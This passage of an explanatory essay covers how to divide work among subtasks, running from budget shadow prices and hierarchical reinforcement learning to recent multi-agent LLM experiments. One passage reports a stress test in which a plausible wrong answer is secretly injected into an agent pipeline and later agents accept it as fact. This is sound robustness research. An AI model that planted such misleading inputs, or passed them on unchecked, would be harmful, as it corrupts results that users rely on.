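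Other recent comparisons don't consistently favour either method. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely two models' rankings of student essays matched those of human markers. For one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.44 on overall quality and between 0.36 and 0.50 on five separate criteria. Llama 3.1-70B reached 0.58 overall but only 0.49 to 0.56 on the criteria. Adding examples and context helped GPT-4o more than splitting the judgment into criteria did, and raised its agreement on the criteria to between 0.47 and 0.55. Combining the criteria by ranking one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion tended to lower agreement.

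*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) examines whether a reference text supports an answer, a question that has nothing to do with purpose. On one set of questions, four judges were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate when judging each claim separately than when using an overall rubric. They were 2 to 7 points less accurate on a second set, but all four were at least as accurate on a third. Developers can use results like these to see which method makes fewer mistakes with a particular kind of text, but the results don't show whether anyone can judge a part without knowing what it is for.

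### When the judges agree with each other

Judges can disagree because they read carelessly or because they have different preferences, and only careless reading is noise. *JudgeProfile* (2026) separates the two by comparing model judges on 87 attributes, including readability, humour and directness. Judges sometimes picked different winners even when they agreed about which of two replies had more of the measured attributes. Scoring humour more carefully won't resolve a disagreement about whether a reply should be funny.

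Developers can also remove the noise without fixing the other problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests a procedure that uses no human verdicts. A model splits a rubric into small criteria, finds the ones on which five judges most often disagree, and rewrites their wording. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. If the clerk's five scorers all take "easy to reach" to mean easy to reach by car, a clearer definition of "easy" will make their scores match, but the scores still won't reflect how easily patients can get there by bus.

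## What must a subtask be told about the purpose?

If the clerk told every worker the whole purpose and everyone else's answers, the town would lose most of what it gains by splitting up the work. The five scorers who took "easy to reach" to mean easy to reach by car needed only a few words about bus passengers, and the accountant needed only a rate and one late finding. In some problems, a short message is provably enough for a worker to do exactly what someone with the whole plan would have asked for. When the parts compete for a limited resource, the message can be a price for that resource. When one part has to start from the state another leaves behind, the message can be a list of what each possible state is worth.

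### A price in place of the other team's plans

Suppose the town has €600,000 left to divide between a team that equips the clinic building and a team that runs the bus. Spending *x* hundred thousand euros on the building produces 12*x* − *x*² points of benefit, and spending *y* hundred thousand on the bus produces 8*y* − *y*², so each extra euro spent on either adds less benefit than the one before.

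An equal split is worth 27 + 15 = 42 points. At that split, a little more money would add benefit at a rate of 12 − 2 × 3 = 6 points per unit in the building but only 8 − 2 × 3 = 2 on the bus, so the town should move money to the building. The best split is 4 and 2, which is worth 32 + 12 = 44 points. Both rates are then 4, and no further move helps. This common rate is the shadow price of money, or what one more unit would add to the overall result. (It is exact only for small amounts. A whole extra unit would add 3.5 points, because the rate falls as the teams spend it.)

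Now suppose the clerk tells each team only that it loses 4 points for every unit it takes. The building team maximizes 12*x* − *x*² − 4*x* and gets *x* = 4. The bus team maximizes 8*y* − *y*² − 4*y* and gets *y* = 2. Each team has found its own share without knowing the size of the budget or even that the other team exists.

Besides the price, each team must already know how to measure its own results in points that mean the same to the council. If the bus team counted passengers and the building team counted treatment rooms, a single price would be useless to them. The price also depends on how much money there is. With €800,000 it would fall to 2, and the shares would be 5 and 3. The accountant's €10 an hour, by contrast, came from the council's values alone. A clerk who reuses last year's shadow price after the budget has changed can therefore mislead the bus team, even if nothing about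 buses or the council's values has changed.

### Finding the price by asking

The clerk can find the price without knowing either team's formula. The method relies on a Lagrange multiplier, written *λ*, which replaces a limit on spending with a charge for spending. The clerk wants the largest total benefit with *x* + *y* = 6, and so considers

*L* = (12*x* − *x*² − *λx*) + (8*y* − *y*² − *λy*) + 6*λ*.

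The first bracket contains only the building team's choice and the second contains only the bus team's choice, so the teams can work separately for any given *λ*.

*Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) describes the following exchange. The clerk announces a price, the teams reply with the amounts they want, and the clerk raises the price if they want too much and lowers it if they want too little. At a price of 2, the teams ask for 5 and 3 units, which is 2 more than there are. If the clerk adds half a point for each unit of excess, the price rises to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, approaching 4. The steps must not be too large. If the clerk added two points for each unit of excess, the price would jump from 2 to 6, the teams would then want 2 units too few, and the price would fall back to 2, repeatedly.

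The clerk could also fix the amounts and ask each team what a little more would be worth. At 3 and 3 the answers are 6 and 2, so the clerk moves some money to the building and asks again. As Boyd and colleagues point out, this method always produces a plan the town can afford, while teams that respond to prices may ask for too much until the price settles. But the price method also gives an upper limit, *L*, on what any affordable plan can be worth. At a price of 2, *L* is 25 + 9 + 12 = 46. At a price of 4 it is 44, which proves that no affordable plan can beat the split of 4 and 2.

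Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is optimal. Suppose the teams' choices at some price use up the budget exactly. A better plan that cost no more would also have been better after paying the price, so the teams would have chosen it. This argument works for benefits of any shape, but it doesn't guarantee that the clerk will find a price at which the requests match the budget. Such a price exists when benefits are concave, meaning each extra unit adds less than the last, because the teams' requests then shrink gradually as the price rises and at some point add up to what the town has.

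The right price may still leave a team unsure how much to take. Suppose every unit were worth exactly 5 points to either team, up to five units each. At a price below 5, the teams would ask for ten units in total, and at a price above 5, they would ask for none. At exactly 5, each team would be equally happy with any amount from zero to five. Davenport and Romberg state in their lecture notes that the price is enough to recover the best plan if only one plan is best at that price. Benefits that fall steadily with each extra unit, as in the clinic example, meet this condition.

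*Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (Dantzig and Wolfe, 1960) deals with problems in which costs and benefits are proportional to amounts. In these problems, several plans often look equally good at the same prices. A coordinator sends out prices, and the manager of each part proposes the plan that looks best at those prices. The coordinator then finds the best mix of new and earlier proposals that fits the overall limits, and this calculation also produces the next prices. The exchange ends after a finite number of rounds. Dantzig and Wolfe thought this gave some justification for leaving decisions to separate managers in a firm. But the coordinator still chooses the final mix, so a manager may have to carry out a blend of two proposals that the manager could not have identified from the prices alone.

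All of this assumes that the parts affect each other only through the shared resource. Everett recommended his method for dividing resources among independent activities, but the evening bus and the late opening hours are not independent. The person assessing the bus can't learn from a price on money that late opening would make the bus worthwhile.

### A dollar per unit of infection risk

A price can be useful even among people who share a goal. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating rules. For example, they could order takeaway food if they put it in the oven for 20 minutes, and they could walk outdoors with friends who stayed six feet away. They later replaced the rules with a charge. Members did as they liked, estimated the risk in microcovids (one microcovid is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease) and paid the house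 $1 for each. To set the rate, they estimated what an infection would cost each member in expected loss of life, added up the amounts and divided by a million.

One member recalled that this greatly reduced the negotiating and that nobody had to enforce anything. The members already trusted each other to be honest, so the charge was useful mainly as information. Someone invited to a dinner that carried 50 microcovids already knew how much the evening mattered to her, and she learned from the $50 charge what her housemates stood to lose, without anyone having to explain the friendship or the housemates' health.

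This is a single recollection, and nobody compared the members' decisions with those they would have made under the rules. The risks were also small enough for the members to add them up without much error. Unlike the clinic's shadow price, the charge reflected the harm from an infection rather than the scarcity of a budget, because the house set no limit on total risk. It still summarised facts about other people that could change, so every member would have needed a new rate if someone with a weak immune system had moved in.

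### Projects that nobody can cut in half

Prices can fail when the choices are all-or-nothing. Suppose the town has 10 units of money and three projects that it can't do in part. Project A costs 6 and yields 9, B costs 5 and yields 7, and C costs 5 and yields 6.9. The best choice is B and C, which together use the whole budget and yield 13.9. Choosing A leaves only 4 units, too few for either of the others.

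The clerk announces a price per unit of money, and each project's manager says yes if the project yields more than it costs at that price.

| Price per unit | Managers who say yes | Total cost | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.50 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1.40 to 1.50 | A | 6 | 9 |
| 1.38 to 1.40 | A and B | 11 | 16 |
| Below 1.38 | A, B and C | 16 | 22.9 |

A yields more per unit than B, so any price low enough to admit B also admits A, and no price selects just B and C. A clerk who lowers the price for as long as the requests fit the budget ends up with A alone and gets about a third less than the best result, even though every manager has answered correctly.

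*A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* proves that multipliers can find the best set of yes-or-no projects only if that set is an extreme point, or corner, of a convex region. On a graph of cost against yield, a straight line from A alone to A with B passes through a yield of 14.6 at a cost of 10. B with C lies below that line, and a price can pick out only combinations on the region's upper edge, so no price can pick out B with C.

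The price is still useful for checking an answer. At 1.40, the same calculation as before shows that no affordable set can yield more than 14.6, so someone who finds B with C by trial and error knows it is within 0.7 of the best possible yield. The failure also matters less when there are many small projects. If the clerk accepts projects in order of yield per unit until one doesn't fit, the loss can't exceed the yield of that one project. That would be a small part of the total for a town choosing among hundreds of road repairs, but it could be most of the total for a town choosing among three buildings.

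Companies have the same difficulty with their divisions. Baumol and Fabian (1964), in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, showed that when divisions make their own decisions, in many cases no prices will lead them to do what is best for the whole company.

O'Neill, Sotkiewicz and colleagues (2001), in *Equilibrium Prices in Markets With Nonconvexities*, wanted a remedy for electricity markets, where power plants are expensive to start and can't be partly started. They used an example from the economist Herbert Scarf in which producers must meet demand for 61 units at the lowest cost.

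| | Smokestack plant | High-tech plant |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 16 | 7 |
| Cost to build | 53 | 30 |
| Cost per unit produced | 3 | 2 |
| Average cost per unit at full capacity | 6.3125 | 6.2857 |

The cheapest plan is to build three smokestack plants and two high-tech plants, with one of the smokestack plants producing 15 units instead of 16. No single price per unit would lead separate owners to carry out this plan. At a price of 3, no owner recovers the cost of building. At 6.3125, the smokestack plant that produces 15 units loses money, while high-tech plants make a profit, so owners would want to keep building more of them. At 6.2857, the high-tech plants break even, but every smokestack plant loses money.

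O'Neill and colleagues suggest treating the decision to build or start a plant as a separate good with its own price. They first find the best plan for the whole market, then fix the yes-or-no decisions and calculate prices for the remaining problem. In Scarf's example, this gives prices of 3 for each unit produced, 53 for building a smokestack plant and 23 for building a high-tech one. The high-tech plant recovers the other 7 of its building cost through its lower running cost. Every owner then breaks even by following the plan. This helps an operator who has to pay independent owners to cooperate, but someone still has to solve the whole problem first, because the extra prices come from the solution.

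### A robot with two doors

Some parts come one after another instead of competing for a budget, so how well a later part goes depends on how an earlier one ended. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then reach a goal, and it loses one point for each step.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Far | 6 | 4 | 10 |

A robot told only to leave the room as quickly as possible takes the nearest door. This completes the subtask perfectly but makes the whole journey five steps longer than necessary.

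The robot is missing the exit value of each door, which is the value to the rest of the task of the state the subtask ends in. Here the exit values are −12 for the near door and −4 for the far one. The robot can now compare −3 − 12 = −15 with −6 − 4 = −10 and choose the far door, without having a map of the building or knowing the goal. Only the difference between the exit values matters, so it would be enough to tell the robot that the far door is worth eight extra steps.

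The clerk could order the robot to use the far door, but the exit values also work from other places in the room. If the robot starts one step from the near door and ten from the far one, the near door is better, with a total of 13 steps instead of 14. The order would then send the robot through the wrong door, but it could still choose correctly using the two exit values.

Dietterich (2008, first published in 2000) analyses a similar maze in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the job into subtasks, which can have subtasks of their own. In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, a programmer decides when each subtask ends and which actions it may use, and the program learns how to carry it out.

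A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is recursively optimal if each subtask does as well as it can by its own standard, given how the subtasks below it behave. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the same hierarchy earns more reward overall. The robot at the near door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, much as the clinic and hospital managers passed a test of their separate choices while the team did badly. The two kinds of optimality coincide if the programmer sets the right exit values and the subtask may use all the basic actions. They also coincide if the room has only one door, because the robot then has no choice of exit. Dietterich thought earlier researchers had missed the problem because they had studied subtasks that could end in only one state.

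### What does a subtask gain by ignoring its context?

Dietterich nevertheless aimed for recursive optimality, because it lets a program learn a subtask without reference to the task around it and then reuse the result in other tasks.

His main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares that must collect a passenger from one of four marked places and deliver them to one of the four. The passenger can be at any of the marked places or in the taxi, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 possible situations. But while the taxi is driving to a marked place, only its own square and that place matter, which leaves 25 × 4 = 100. When driving to the pickup, the program can ignore the passenger's destination and whether anyone is in the taxi. It can also learn once how to drive to a marked place and use that skill for both the pickup and the delivery.

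MAXQ stores the value of a situation as a sum of pieces that belong to different subtasks. Suppose each action costs 1 point, a delivery earns 20, and the passenger is waiting one square north of the taxi. The total value is

−1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

The first −1 is for the move north, and the 0 means no driving remains after it. The next −1 is for picking up the passenger, and the 12 is the total for everything after the pickup, which is 20 points for the delivery minus 8 for the actions it takes.

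MAXQ learned much faster than a standard method without a hierarchy, but only when its subtasks ignored irrelevant facts. When Dietterich made them consider every fact, MAXQ did about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse. Splitting up the job therefore seems to speed up learning mostly by letting each subtask ignore what is irrelevant to it.

Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted subtasks that could ignore irrelevant facts without giving up hierarchical optimality. Their approach divides the value of a choice *u* in a situation *ω* into three parts:

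*Q*(*ω*, *u*) = *Q*ᵣ(*ω*, *u*) + *Q*_c(*ω*, *u*) + *Q*ₑ(*ω*, *u*).

*Q*ᵣ is the expected reward while the program carries out *u*, *Q*_c is the reward from then until the subtask ends, and *Q*ₑ is the reward after it ends. For the robot's first step towards the far door, the three parts are −1, −5 and −4. For its first step towards the near door, they are −1, −2 and −12. MAXQ includes only the first two parts, plus any exit values that the programmer has guessed in advance. With the first two parts alone, the near door has the higher total, −3 compared with −6 for the far door.

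Andre and Russell reported that their method learned better policies faster and could transfer skills from one problem to another. But *Q*ₑ can be hard to learn, because it covers everything that happens after the subtask, while the first two parts cover only what happens inside it. For a taxi that serves one passenger after another, *Q*ₑ includes the fares and delays of every future trip, which can depend on almost anything in the city.

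### Sending down only what matters later

Programmers therefore seemed to have to choose between ignoring exit values, which can lead to bad decisions, and learning them, which takes great effort. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012; first presented in 2006) showed that in many cases neither is necessary.

They divide the knowledge between the subtask and its parent, the larger task that called it. The subtask learns how its choices affect the state in which it will end, and the parent supplies the value of each such state. The program combines them by taking an average:

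*Q*ₑ(*ω*, *u*) = Σ *P*(*ω*′ | *ω*, *u*) · *V*(*ω*′),

where *P*(*ω*′ | *ω*, *u*) is the probability that the subtask ends in state *ω*′ after choice *u*, and *V*(*ω*′) is the parent's value for that state. If the robot's far door were stuck half the time and forced it out by the near one, the robot could work out the new odds itself and use the same two exit values. The parent's values depend partly on what happens after the parent ends, so the program calculates them from values that the parent received in the same way from the task above it.

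A full list of values would still be enormous if it had to cover every feature of the world. Marthi and colleagues show that it needs to include only variables "that the parent cares about and the child affects", where the child is the subtask. Their example is a taxi driver who owns shares. The stock market affects how well off the driver will be at the end of a trip, but the driver's route doesn't affect the stock market. The shares add the same amount to the value of every route, so leaving them out doesn't change which route is best.

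They tested this on progressively harder versions of the problem. In one version, the taxi pays a toll when traffic is heavy, and the traffic changes each time the taxi serves a passenger. The change doesn't depend on which passenger the taxi serves, so the message can leave traffic out. In another version, the traffic changes every minute, so the choice of passenger affects it, but only through how long the trip takes. The parent can average over the likely traffic and send down a value for each finishing time and place.

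If the taxi might drive over a cliff and end the whole job, the choice between a safe, stingy passenger and a generous one in the mountains depends on how much future income the taxi would lose in a fall. The message must now include future tolls, even if the choice of passenger doesn't affect traffic, because a fall would end those tolls too.

When minute-by-minute traffic and cliffs occur together, Marthi and colleagues found no short message that is exact. The taxi may later reach a fork between a slow, safe road and a fast, dangerous one, and the better road depends on how heavy the traffic is by then. Today's traffic helps predict that, so it affects where and when the trip is likely to end, even though it doesn't slow the taxi down. Marthi and colleagues suggest approximating the possibilities with a few cases, such as being in no hurry now but in a hurry at the fork.

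The experiments used small simulated worlds. On a grid of 36 squares with two passengers, the method that ignored exit values learned a slightly worse policy than the others, because it took generous passengers to remote places too often. In the versions with traffic, learning was much faster when the programmers specified which variables the program could leave out or summarise, but it still took tens or hundreds of thousands of samples.

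Exit values can also solve the problem of the three projects. Suppose one person decides about project A and then hands the remaining money to someone who decides about B and C. The remaining money is worth 0 if it is less than 5 units, 7 if it is at least 5 but less than 10, and 13.9 if it is 10. Accepting A gives 9 + 0 and rejecting it gives 0 + 13.9, so the first person correctly rejects A. A single price fails here because it treats every unit of money as worth the same, while exit values can jump at 5 and 10 units. But someone has to work out the best use of every possible remainder, and with twenty projects and several kinds of resource the list could get very long.

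### From exit values to instructions

The same condition can help people decide what to include in an instruction, even though they seldom send each other tables of exit values. Suppose a builder can lay the clinic's concrete floor in three days, or in five with channels for cables. If the builder leaves the channels out, an electrician will need six extra days to cut them. A builder told only to lay the floor quickly will leave them out and delay the clinic by four days. Telling the builder that channels will save the electrician six days is enough to prevent this.

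The channels belong in the builder's instruction, because the builder decides whether to include them and the electrician's work depends on them. The instruction can leave out the cable's arrival date, which matters to the electrician but which the builder can't affect, and the colour of the concrete, which a carpet will cover. The finishing date belongs in the instruction too, and the cost of missing it can replace the reasons it matters. If the builder knows that each day of delay costs the town €2,000, there is no need to mention the nurses' contracts, the rent on the old surgery or the patients on the bus.

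A general instruction to be careful is much less useful. If the builder might hit a gas main and end the project, how much to spend on a survey depends on the value of everything the town would lose, just as the right choice for the taxi depends on the income lost if it falls off a cliff. The builder can't tell from "be careful" whether that value is €10,000 or €1.5 million. An instruction may also need to cover news that arrives during the job, such as "leave out the channels if the electrician cancels."

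Stating the purpose has an advantage over listing values, because a list covers only the endings its author thought of. Suppose the builder finds an old well under the floor. The clerk's list has no value for that, but a builder who knows the room will hold a heavy X-ray machine can see that filling the well properly is worth a delay. How much the purpose helps depends on what the builder knows. Someone who has never worked with electricians could hear all about the clinic's forty computers and still not think of channels, let alone work out that they would save six days. For that person, the specific number is more useful. An instruction that gives both the purpose and the main exit values is probably safer than either alone.

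### Who can write the message?

Whoever writes the short instruction about channels has to know both what later work depends on and what the builder can change. That knowledge may be split between a clerk who knows that cables will run under the floor and a builder who knows that a floor can have channels in it. In the method of Marthi and colleagues, a programmer with a view of the whole job says in advance which variables each subtask can ignore. If nobody does, the program passes everything on, which is always safe but loses most of the benefit of ignoring variables.

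The clerk and the builder could instead exchange messages. The builder lists the options, three days without channels or five days with them, and the clerk asks the electrician what each would be worth. This resembles Dantzig and Wolfe's procedure, in which the people who know the parts make the proposals. The exchange takes an extra round of messages, and it fails if the builder doesn't think channels are worth mentioning.

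Dietterich describes a version of this for programs. If the programmer can't say which exit is better, the program can have several copies of the subtask that differ only in their exit values and learn which one works best. In the two-door example, one copy would favour the near door and the other the far one. Neither copy would need the reason for favouring its door, because the parent task would choose between them.

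When nobody understands the whole, prices are often easier to find than exit values. The clerk can start from any price, because the teams' requests show whether to raise or lower it. But each team has to understand its own part well enough to respond to each price, and the town can't spend anything until the price settles.

Exit values usually depend on later work that nobody has planned yet. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at these values, solves all the subtasks, calculates what each exit state would be worth under that solution, revises the guesses, and repeats. They proved that this eventually leads to a hierarchically optimal policy. But solving the subtasks repeatedly can take longer than solving the original problem as a whole.

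A robot that learns from its own journeys can also get stuck on a bad guess. If its first guess for the far door is −20, the estimated total for that route is −26 points, so the robot keeps using the near door and never corrects the guess to the true figure of −4. Learning programs avoid this by sometimes trying actions that look worse.

Dietterich concluded that in practice the programmer has to supply the values. In his experiments, he simply gave every acceptable ending a value of 0 and every other ending a large penalty, such as −100. He says this worked very well on his test problems. But this rule can't distinguish between two acceptable endings, such as leaving a room by one door or the other. A programmer can also easily define an acceptable ending badly. In his maze, a natural definition would end the second room's subtask when the robot either reached the goal or left the room.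 Over most of that room a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot would go back to the first room, leave it again, and repeat this forever.

A program can run its subtasks thousands of times to improve its guesses, and a health service that has built fifty clinics will have learned that cable channels matter. A town building its first clinic lacks that experience, but it can check in with the builder each day instead of waiting for the floor to be finished, much as MAXQ can reconsider the whole task after every step. To do this, MAXQ must also learn values for half-finished subtasks. The town could also hire the electrician before anyone pours the concrete. That might delay the floor by a week, but it would let the builder ask about the cables while there is still time to change the floor.

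## Do AI agents do better when each one knows the overall aim?

Developers now divide long jobs among AI agents, language models that work in a series of steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a spreadsheet. Someone has to decide what to tell each agent. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that agents given very little information can do extremely well when fixed rules determine each step. These experiments are weaker evidence on whether knowing the overall aim helps, because they mostly varied how much of the work or how many of the facts each agent was given.

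### A million moves without a mistake

The most striking success with narrow context comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading large language models (LLMs) of the time could write out a full solution for five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

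Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate agent, a fresh copy of the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Each agent received the rules, a fixed strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier moves. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The agent returned its move and the new position, which the program passed to the next agent.

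Several copies answered each subtask, and the program accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each copy is right with probability *p* and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer. The right answer then gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If copies are right 99% of the time, a single copy per move would make about 10,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes would reduce that to about one mistake, and a lead of four to about 0.01. Voting works best on very small subtasks. If each agent made ten moves at a time, two copies would agree only if all ten moves matched, and the computation needed to reach a clear lead would grow exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

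Voting fails if the copies tend to make the same mistake, so before counting votes the program also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare for discarding them to change the overall error rate much, but discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. In the published wrong answers for that move, the agents had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. The correct move eventually won, and the system finished the puzzle without an error.

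The instructions also included the goal of getting the stack onto the third peg, so the experiment didn't test agents who lacked the overall aim. But the agents hardly needed to know the goal, because following the strategy would achieve it anyway. With an even number of disks, always moving the smallest one clockwise takes the stack to the third peg, and moving it anticlockwise takes the stack to the second. Someone who wanted the stack on the second peg could change "clockwise" to "anticlockwise", and the agents could follow the new rule without knowing why. As with the exit values that determined which door the robot used, someone who understood the whole task had built the goal into the local instruction.

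Meyerson and colleagues separate this kind of execution from insight, which includes finding the strategy. They also ran a small trial in which agents chose how to split up the multiplication of two large numbers. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit problem right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But the correct answer to a multiplication problem doesn't depend on why someone wants it, so the trial doesn't show how agents would divide a job that depends on its purpose. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be split into such small steps.

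### Should agents share everything?

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) summarises opposing advice on dividing work among agents, published in June 2025 by the AI companies Cognition and Anthropic. Cognition argued that systems of several agents are fragile because context and implicit decisions are scattered among them. For example, a builder who leaves out the cable channels has made a decision about the electrician's work without telling anyone. Anthropic reported that a lead agent that delegated to subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on the company's own test of research tasks, though it used far more tokens.

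Both companies could be right about different kinds of work. When three agents each look up the price of a different building plot, their findings don't affect how the others should search, but when they each design part of the same building, nearly every choice affects another agent's work. Anthropic's figure also doesn't isolate the effect of what the subagents knew, because its system differed from a single agent in other ways too. Santos points out that many prominent comparisons change the model, the tools, the length of the instructions and the task at once.

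### From one worker to five

Santos changed only which worker did which part, keeping the model, tools and checks the same. The task was to work out the value-added tax (VAT) on a sale, often between two countries. It has five steps: classify the goods or services, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the supplier charges the tax or the customer pays it directly (a reverse charge). A conventional program with fixed rules supplied the right answers for 40 invented cases.

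Each arrangement handled every case five times, for 200 runs in total. In one arrangement, a single agent worked alone. In the other four, a coordinating program handed out the steps, checked the form of each answer and requested another if the check failed. The two-worker version gave the first two steps to one worker and the last three to another. The three-worker version split the first two steps between two workers, and the five-worker version gave each step to a different worker. The table shows the step where each incorrect run first went wrong. No run first went wrong at classification or exemptions.

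| Arrangement | Correct (95% interval) | First wrong on country | First wrong on rate | First wrong on reverse charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 75.5% (66.5 to 84.0) | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One coordinated worker | 72.0% (62.5 to 81.0) | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers | 83.0% (75.0 to 91.0) | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers | 83.0% (74.5 to 91.5) | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Five workers | 77.0% (68.5 to 85.5) | 6 | 1 | 39 |

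The two intermediate splits produced the fewest errors. Agents that handled the whole case often chose the wrong country, but workers with narrower jobs rarely or never did. With five workers, 39 of the 46 incorrect runs first went wrong at the final step, where one worker combined the others' answers.

The table is weak evidence that this last worker knew too little. The single coordinated worker saw the entire case, yet its first error came at the final step in 33 of its 56 incorrect runs. The last of the three workers also started with much the same information as the last of the five. It saw the invoice lines, the classification and the country, but it looked up the rate and checked the exemptions itself, while the last of the five received those results from others. Doing related steps together may have helped more than having extra facts.

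The differences are also too uncertain to establish that an intermediate number of workers is best. Santos decided in advance to count that hypothesis as supported only if an intermediate split beat both extremes by a margin whose interval excluded zero. Two workers beat one by 11 points (1 to 21) but beat five by only 6 (−0.5 to 12.5), so Santos reports the hypothesis as unsupported. None of the four main comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When Santos gave the lone agent longer instructions, so that it used about as many tokens as the two workers, it reached 76.5%, which is 6.5 points below the two workers, but the interval again includes zero.

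A pilot of this size is useful for finding where errors occur and for planning a larger study, which Santos estimates would need about 90 cases. The pilot used one low-cost model, and a stronger one might do so well on every arrangement that the differences between arrangements shrink.

The experiment also concerns facts more than purposes. The tax on an invoice, like the length of the clinic's access road, doesn't depend on who asks or why. But a flaw in Santos's first design shows how much it can matter which facts a worker receives. The worker who had to calculate the tax received the invoice amounts only if an earlier worker happened to copy them into its answer. With two workers, cases that needed an amount consistently failed, and explaining the aim to the last worker wouldn't have supplied the missing amounts. Santos then required workers to see every field their answer needs, and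 ran the whole comparison again.

### How a plausible mistake spreads

A worker who can't see the original facts has to trust what others pass on. Santos tested this by secretly replacing one step's answer with a wrong one that had the correct format and a plausible reference to a rule. Accuracy fell from 72% to 40.5% with one coordinated worker, from 83% to 34.5% with two or three, and from 77% to 31% with five. Later workers treated any answer that had passed the format check as fact. The system replaced the false answer in about 78% of cases, but the new answer could also be wrong, and other workers might already have used the old one.

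Interruptions did much less damage. In fact, when Santos cut off the single coordinated worker's first attempt and made it start again, its accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, the highest in the study. The restarts used almost three times as many tokens, and Santos hadn't planned this comparison as a test. Still, the result suggests that a developer with tokens to spare might gain as much from repeated attempts as from dividing the work better.

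*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a mistake travels down a chain of calculations. The researchers simulated the chain with a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and introduced a fault near the start. When the fault left a plausible but wrong value or an unclear instruction, an average of 0.93 later stages went wrong in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage chain, with 120 runs at each length. The researchers acknowledge that this increase is partly built into the test, because each stage calculates with the previous stage's result.

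The type of fault mattered more. When a tool failed, the model did the arithmetic itself and always got the right final answer. When it received a corrupted number, it never recovered in 30 runs, and retrying reproduced the mistake. When the instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right answer 30% of the time (13 to 47%).

Chen and colleagues then presented the same calculations as a loan application that passed through an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and a manager. The success rate on ambiguous instructions rose to 40%, which they attribute to the business roles helping the model guess what was meant. This is consistent with the idea that knowing what a calculation is for helps to interpret it. But the rise amounts to three extra successes in 30 runs, and the same change of setting reduced the rate of recovery after tool failures from 100% to 70%.

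Chen and colleagues got a much clearer result in a further test, which let the model look for faults and correct them, with or without a trusted copy of the value from the previous stage. The model recovered from 67% of the hidden faults with the trusted value but only 8% without it, so being allowed to fix mistakes helped little when it had nothing to compare its input against.

### Agents that know the aim and lose sight of it

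An agent can also know the aim at the start and then stop using it. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one agent works through a long job by setting itself smaller goals. The paper illustrates four kinds of failure with the example of reviewing a company's software subscriptions to decide which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. It doesn't measure how often each kind occurs.

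- The agent converts every contract to a monthly cost so that it can compare them. This hides the fact that one annual contract renews automatically next week, which is the deadline the review is about.
- It notices that most activity in one tool comes from automated accounts, but later compares only human logins, so a heavily used tool looks idle.
- It cancels a cheap, rarely used tool to meet the budget and breaks a connection that another tool depends on.
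- It builds a consistent list from the finance department's workbook, which doesn't include subscriptions that employees put on their own cards.

Reminding an agent of the aim would probably help most with the first failure. An agent that remembers it is deciding about renewals has a reason to keep the renewal dates next to the monthly costs. To avoid the second and third, the agent also needs particular facts about the tools. In the fourth, nothing in the workbook shows that anything is missing, so the agent has to think to look elsewhere.

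Real office tasks give an agent many chances to lose track of the overall aim. Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed one successful run and found 53 goals nested up to ten levels deep. They also trained a model on 363 office tasks, and its score on a software engineering test rose by 5.8 percentage points, although the training included no programming. Comparing runs from before and after training, they found that the trained model was better at keeping to the larger requirements while it worked on details. Keeping to the overall aim may therefore depend partly on a skill that models can learn, as well as on what they are told. The researchers don't claim to have shown which feature of the training tasks caused the improvement.

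Other developers build the reminder into the system. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for everyday requests, such as researching a topic and then updating a set of slides. The program divides a request into at most six subtasks but keeps the original request as the aim of them all. Later subtasks receive the earlier answers and files, but not the full record of how the agent produced them. At the end, the program checks the finished product against the original request and tries to fix any faults.

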